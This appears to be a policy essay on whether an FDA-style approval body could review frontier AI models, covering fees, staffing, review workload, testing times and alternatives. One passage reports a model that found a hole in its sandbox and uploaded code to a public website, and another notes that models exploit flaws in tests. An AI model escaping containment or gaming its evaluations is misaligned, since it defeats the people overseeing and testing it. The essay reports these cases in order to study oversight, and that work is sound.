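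None of the AI proposals includes an equivalent of the FDA's public commitment letter. Companies that paid for an AI body would almost certainly ask for deadlines in return, as drugmakers did in 1992. A published agreement would at least let outsiders see what the companies had asked for. If the drug record is a guide, the agreement should include goals for monitoring models after release, because regulators tend to move staff from work without deadlines to work with them.

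Drug fees also expire every five years. Five years would be too long for rules about AI, whose testers may need new methods every few months, but a shorter term would give six payers frequent chances to threaten the budget. Congress could make the fee permanent and review only the goals, so that a dispute about testing would not put staff salaries at risk.

### What a review body would cost

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it would take in the yearly cost of each of these programs in the following time:

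| Program | Yearly amount | Time for Anthropic to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, as the June draft would authorize it | $100 million | 13 hours |
| All prescription drug fees, fiscal year 2025 | $1.458 billion | 8 days |
| All FDA fees requested for fiscal year 2027 | $3.9 billion | 21 days |

One AI company could pay for the entire prescription drug fee program with about 2% of a year's revenue. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and paying a quarter of the drug fee total would have added $365 million to that loss. An AI body would have far fewer products to review than the FDA, however, and a $100 million annual budget split evenly among six companies would cost each about $17 million.

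The same figures weaken the case for using industry money at all. Replacing prescription drug fees with taxes would require raising the FDA's appropriation by 39%, while $100 million for AI testing is less than 3% of that appropriation. The objection that taxpayers can't afford it is serious for drugs but hardly applies to AI testing. Congress could also charge the companies, send the money to the Treasury and fund the testers through the ordinary budget, so that no tester's job depended on a company's goodwill. AI companies could fairly object, as drugmakers did in 1985, that nothing guaranteed the money would reach the reviewers.

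Qualified people are harder to get than money. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA spent about $340,000 in fees and taxes on drug review for each full-time post. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 290 people. If a tester able to judge a frontier model cost $1 million a year, including computing, it would pay for 100. The Council on Foreign Relations piece calls such talent the scarcest resource, because most of these people work for the AI companies. Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the supply further. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

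## Whether an approval body could keep pace with AI releases

An approval body could fall behind AI developers in two ways. It might have too few people to review all the models that companies submit, or it might have enough people but take so long over each model that a better one is waiting by the time it decides. Hiring can solve the first problem but helps less with the second, because some tests take a fixed number of days however many people work on them.

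### How many models would be under review

By Little's law, the average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time a review takes. Google DeepMind released four models in 49 days in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, it would have about 2.4 models under review at any moment if each review took 30 days (4 ÷ 49 × 30). If each took 10 months, the FDA's standard goal for drugs, it would have about 25 under review once the pace had lasted 10 months.

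If a review took 10 months, Google would submit about two dozen newer models while waiting for a decision on one. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, estimates that a leading model stays the best for 41 days on average, so the lead would change about seven times during one review.

If every developer had to wait 10 months, approved models would still compete mostly with others that had waited as long. But the public would be using models 10 months older than those inside the labs, and any model not covered by the rule, such as a foreign one, would have a 10-month head start. A 30-day review would do far less damage if it applied to everyone. A developer that had to wait 30 days while its rivals did not would lose about three-quarters of a 41-day lead.

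The release rate for the whole industry depends on which models are counted. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 23 flagship releases from seven developers in roughly the first half of 2026, or one every eight days. It leaves out image and video models and treats several models launched on the same day as one. Another post by Tunguz (2026) puts all releases from major labs at about 20 a month.

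| Assumption | Under review with a 30-day review | Under review with a 10-month review |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, four models in 49 days | 2.4 | 25 |
| Seven developers, one flagship model every eight days | 3.8 | 38 |
| All major labs, 20 models a month | 20 | 200 |

Both industry counts are one person's tally, but the result is proportional to the count, so a 20% error in the count produces a 20% error in the result.

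An agency of ordinary size could handle these numbers, though deciding within weeks would be harder. At 50 submissions a year, the FDA would have about 42 novel drugs under review, slightly more than the 38 flagship AI models in the table. Even 20 models a month would be a quarter of the rate at which generic drug applications arrived in 2012.

The pace could also change quickly. By Segreto's count, the average gap between flagship releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, then eight. Each halving doubles the number of models under review, and an agency that takes years to recruit and train reviewers could not double its staff every year. But Segreto warns against projecting the trend, because some of it came from new companies and a one-time switch to smaller, more frequent updates. Gaps at individual companies were longer, at 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI.

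### How many testers each model would need

Suppose each review takes 25 full-time testers four weeks, or 4,000 hours, a plausible reading of what Anthropic reported for Fable 5. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI, the US testing center, costs about $350,000 a year in full. On those assumptions, reviewing the seven developers' flagship models in 30 days each would take about 94 testers and $33 million a year. Reviewing all 20 models a month would take 500 testers and $175 million a year. These estimates exclude computing, managers and the people who design the tests.

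IFP's budget for a well-funded CAISI, which predates the June executive order, sets aside $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. That would pay for about 39 people, or 10 for each flagship model under review. Each model would get much shallower testing than Fable did. IFP says the work needs so many people because testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out what it can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

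An average also understates the staff a body would need, because releases bunch together. If flagship models arrived at random, more than four would be under review about a third of the time, and more than six about 9% of the time. A body with four teams of 25 people would often be short of staff, while one with six teams (150 people) would usually have enough. Rivals that time their launches to answer each other would make the bunching worse.

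CAISI has shown that a small body can test many models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). But that is well under two a month since its founding in 2023, and the time that outside testers get with each model has been short. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them:

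| Model | Outside tester | Testing time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Britain's AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Britain's AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. That is 28 calendar days, almost all of the 30-day window in the US order.

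### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, whose theory explains why drug regulators wait, has also asked whether their methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A company whose approval depends on its tests will do more testing than it otherwise would, and one that expects to return with new products has a reason to be honest with the regulator.

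This works for drugs for several reasons. A drug is a particular molecule, so everyone knows which product the FDA approved. Regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens from trials on thousands of people. They can also see that a trial is taking place, and it's hard to sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale.

AI models are much harder to define than drugs. A developer can retrain a model slightly, or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes also weaken the evidence. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because all of them took the same drug, but a regulator may learn little about one version of a model from reports about an earlier one.

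They also doubt that anyone can quantify the worst risks. Testers can describe some dangers without being able to estimate their probability, and nobody has thought of others yet. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, resembles the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices.

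A thief could also copy and use an unreleased AI model, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf harms nobody. A model released in one country can harm people in every other country, so a national approval rule protects people less for AI than for drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they don't rule it out. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-center operators could notice an unreported one. If costs keep the number of developers small, a regulator can watch them all. An earlier draft, Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also makes this point about the number of developers and adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than others. The evidence since 2024 on the number of developers is fairly encouraging, because only six companies signed the White House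 commitment in September 2026.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest building up to approval through lighter rules, as the United States did with drugs between 1906 and 1962. The FDA also learned over time to accept early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, in place of longer survival. AI testers would need a similar measurement, one that they can take in days and that reliably predicts serious harm. Carpenter and Ezell admit that with a gradual approach, the worst harm might come before approval is in place. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the same problem in California's AI law, where rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late leave people exposed.

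The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests applying FDA methods to particular uses of AI, because a tester can check whether a tool for reading X-rays is safe and works. It describes financial regulation as a better guide for the underlying general-purpose models. Applying FDA methods only to particular uses would make testing much easier, but it would leave out cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that led governments to consider approval.

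### What has become harder since 2024

The science of testing has fallen further behind. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that models were advancing faster than the benchmarks for hacking skill. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI is not keeping up with its capabilities, and wants public, standardized testing tools. Taylor set up the US testing center but now runs an AI company, and so may have a commercial interest in such tools.

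Some dangers also take a long time to appear. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work unattended for days or weeks. Limited internal use had exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then uploaded code to a public website. Earlier models had given up instead. OpenAI paused access and restored it in stages.

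Adding testers cannot shorten a test that involves watching such a model work for two weeks. If the test revealed a problem and the developer took a week to fix it, a repeat of the test would end on day 35, after a 30-day window had closed.

Opponents of approval stress the harm from delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months. That is a strong argument against a 10-month review, which could take as long as the model lasts, but a much weaker one against a 30-day review, which would take 7% to 10% of that time. The article also blames FDA delay for the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, although the agency's review takes only about one of those years.

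Qualified testers remain scarce. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add capacity by having the Pentagon approve federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have already worked on AI and cybersecurity, and their income doesn't depend on AI companies.

Open-weight and foreign models would be the largest gap in an approval system. The US center assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, only after its release on June 16, 2026, according to NIST, its parent agency. An approval body could stop American companies from hosting such a model but not stop people from running their own copies. If open models trailed the best closed ones by six months, a 10-month review would leave approved American models behind unreviewed foreign ones, but a 30-day review would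 not.

### Reviewing fewer models

The simplest way to save work is to review only models above a capability threshold. On the figures above, reviewing flagship models instead of all major releases would cut the number of models to review from 20 to about four. Most everyday use might then go unreviewed. Tunguz reports that 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, goes to models below the state of the art.

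The threshold could move with the frontier or stay fixed. A threshold that always covered the best few models would keep the workload steady, but dangerous abilities would escape review once they became common. A fixed threshold would keep covering those abilities, but more models would cross it each year until it excluded almost none. Developers would also need to know where the threshold was. In October 2026, when the US framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not tell. Models above the threshold would still need full premarket approval.

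An approval body could also review a family of models once and then require only notice of small changes. The FDA does this for approved drugs. For a major manufacturing change, a company sends the agency an application called a supplement and waits for approval. For many moderate changes, it also sends a supplement but may ship the altered product after 30 days unless the FDA objects. It reports minor changes once a year.

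Since December 2022 the law has also let makers of medical devices agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, which suits AI software that its maker keeps retraining. The maker submits a plan listing the changes it expects to make, the tests it will run on each and the results it must get. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. But the agency is still working out how to handle newer systems. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI, both before and after sale.

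If Google's four models had belonged to one family, with a 30-day review for the first and a five-day check for each of the others, an average of 0.9 models would have been under review at a time instead of 2.4. The shorter check is risky because a small change to a model could have a large effect. A chemist can show that two tablets contain the same molecule, but no equivalent test exists for two versions of a model, so the body would have to rely on the models' behavior. A developer could commit in its plan, for example, to keeping every update at or below an agreed score on hacking tests, and any update that scored higher would need a full review.

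A model family would still need approval, but its updates would need only notice, as long as the body kept the power to object. That works only if the developer runs the tests and reports them honestly. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a July 2026 article in Model Republic, found that companies seemed not to keep such commitments when they conflicted with shipping a model. The article draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for such failures.

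### Making each review faster

Testers could start before a model is finished, as regulators did with COVID-19 vaccines. If a review took 60 days and 45 of them overlapped with training, the developer would wait only 15 days at the end. The total work would not fall, however. With a new model every 12 days, the approval body would have about five under review at any time, and testers would waste some effort on versions that the developer later changed. METR, for example, had only seven days to test an early version of GPT-4.5. Early testing would still count as approval if the decision rested on checks of the final model.

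Automation would reduce the hours each review takes. If 2,500 of a review's 4,000 hours went into running tests and software cut that by 90%, the total would fall to 1,750 hours and the team would shrink from 25 people to 11. The remaining hours would go to judgment, such as deciding what a strange result means.

IFP expects that good tests could run for many years before needing major updates. The summer's reports on hacking benchmarks make that look optimistic, and testers would probably have to replace tests several times a year. Models can also exploit flaws in a test, and a developer can train a model to pass a fixed one. Automated testing is compatible with approval if officials read the results and decide. If a passing score released the model automatically, the system would be closer to product certification and would depend entirely on the quality of its tests.

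### Stages and permanent examiners

A developer can release a model to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This gives defenders early use of a powerful model and produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. OpenAI's experience shows that limited use can reveal a lot. But the first users still bear some risk, and staged release does not work for open-weight models.

Follow-up is also easy to neglect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 on condition that companies ran further trials. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. Staged release therefore counts as approval only if the developer needs permission for each new stage, since widening access automatically would leave the public to test the model.

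Another option is to place government examiners permanently inside the companies, as bank regulators do. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures on each large bank every quarter, as Carpenter and Ezell note. Placing 25 examiners at each of six AI companies would take only 150 people. They would already know a model when the company finished it, saving the days an outside team spends learning how it works. They could also see how the company used its models internally.

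Examiners resident at one company could not help when another had a rush, so a body would still need a central team. Carpenter's theory also suggests that a regulator decides faster for companies it knows, so a new developer without resident examiners would wait longer. Working closely with a company is also a risk, as the FDA's work with the maker of Aduhelm showed. Moving examiners between companies every year or two would reduce that risk, but some of the knowledge they had gained would be lost.

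Examiners also need independence from politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 staff at the US center, by then renamed CAISSI, were under new instructions to report informally to a White House office. Bank examiners supervise a business as it runs, and resident examiners who did the same at AI companies would not be approving models. They would become part of an approval system if a company needed their consent to release a model.

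### A minimum testing period

Unlike a deadline, which limits how long reviewers may take, a minimum period guarantees them time. The European code's 20 business days, if binding, would have ruled out the three working days that AISI had with Opus 4.6. A minimum doesn't reduce the work of review, and it delays every model it covers, including safe ones, but it removes the advantage a developer gains by cutting testing short. It is a waiting period rather than an approval process unless the testers can refuse approval at the end.

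Most proposals would start the review period before public release, but a company's own staff may have been using the model for months by then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing should begin earlier, because misuse, theft and misbehavior by the model itself are all possible during internal use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release could make things worse. Companies use their newest models to build the next ones, so a flawed model could already have shaped its successor, while the public and outside researchers would know less about what the labs had. Anthropic, for instance, began using Mythos internally on February 24, 2026 and had still not released it publicly four months later. The AI Futures Notes piece makes its argument tentatively and accepts that delay probably reduces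 the near-term risk of misuse.

A minimum period before internal use would address both concerns. Drug law similarly makes companies wait 30 days before beginning human trials. The wait would be harder to enforce for AI, because a drug trial involves hospitals and patients, while engineers can try out a half-trained model without anyone outside the company knowing. The rule would also have to define when trying out a model becomes using it. Resident examiners could see how engineers were using a model, so their presence would make the minimum period much easier to enforce.

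### What drug deadlines imply for a 30-day window

If Congress turned the June order's voluntary 30 days into a binding deadline, the evidence from drug reviews would become relevant. Drugs that the FDA approved close to their goal dates had more safety problems later. If rushing caused even part of that difference, the whole of a 30-day review would be at risk, because every day of it is close to the deadline.

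A 30-day limit would hardly affect minor updates, which testers could finish checking sooner anyway. For a new flagship model, the European minimum alone takes 28 days, so the limit would nearly always cut some of the work short. This could do more damage than rushing an FDA review. A hurried FDA reviewer reads a finished trial less carefully, but AI testers produce much of the evidence themselves and would have to drop whole experiments.

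The effect of a 30-day deadline would depend on what happened on day 31. If a model could go on sale before its review was finished, as drugs could under the 1938 law, developers would gain by giving reviewers access late. If the model had to stay off the market, the theory of deadlines predicts that officials would approve doubtful models whenever a refusal would cause them more trouble than an approval. A refusal and a second 30-day round would use up most of a model's 41 days in the lead, so companies would fight refusals hard.

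Drug review suggests some remedies. The FDA added two months and extra meetings to its reviews of novel drugs in fiscal year 2013, and first-round approvals became more common. A 45-day AI review with time to fix problems could be quicker overall than two rounds of 30 days. The clock could start only when testers have working access to the final model and, like the European drug clock, stop while they wait for the developer. One extension, with a published reason, would let testers finish a difficult case instead of rushing an approval or formally refusing it. These measures would help only if the approval body had enough staff.

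Faster testing also helps little if officials ignore the results. The US center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

The length of review should also depend on how easily a developer could undo a mistake. In Carpenter's theory, waiting is valuable partly because an agency cannot take back a bad approval. This applies fully to published weights but much less to a hosted model, which its developer can switch off. That is a good reason to allow 30 days for a hosted model and considerably longer for an equally capable model whose weights will be published.
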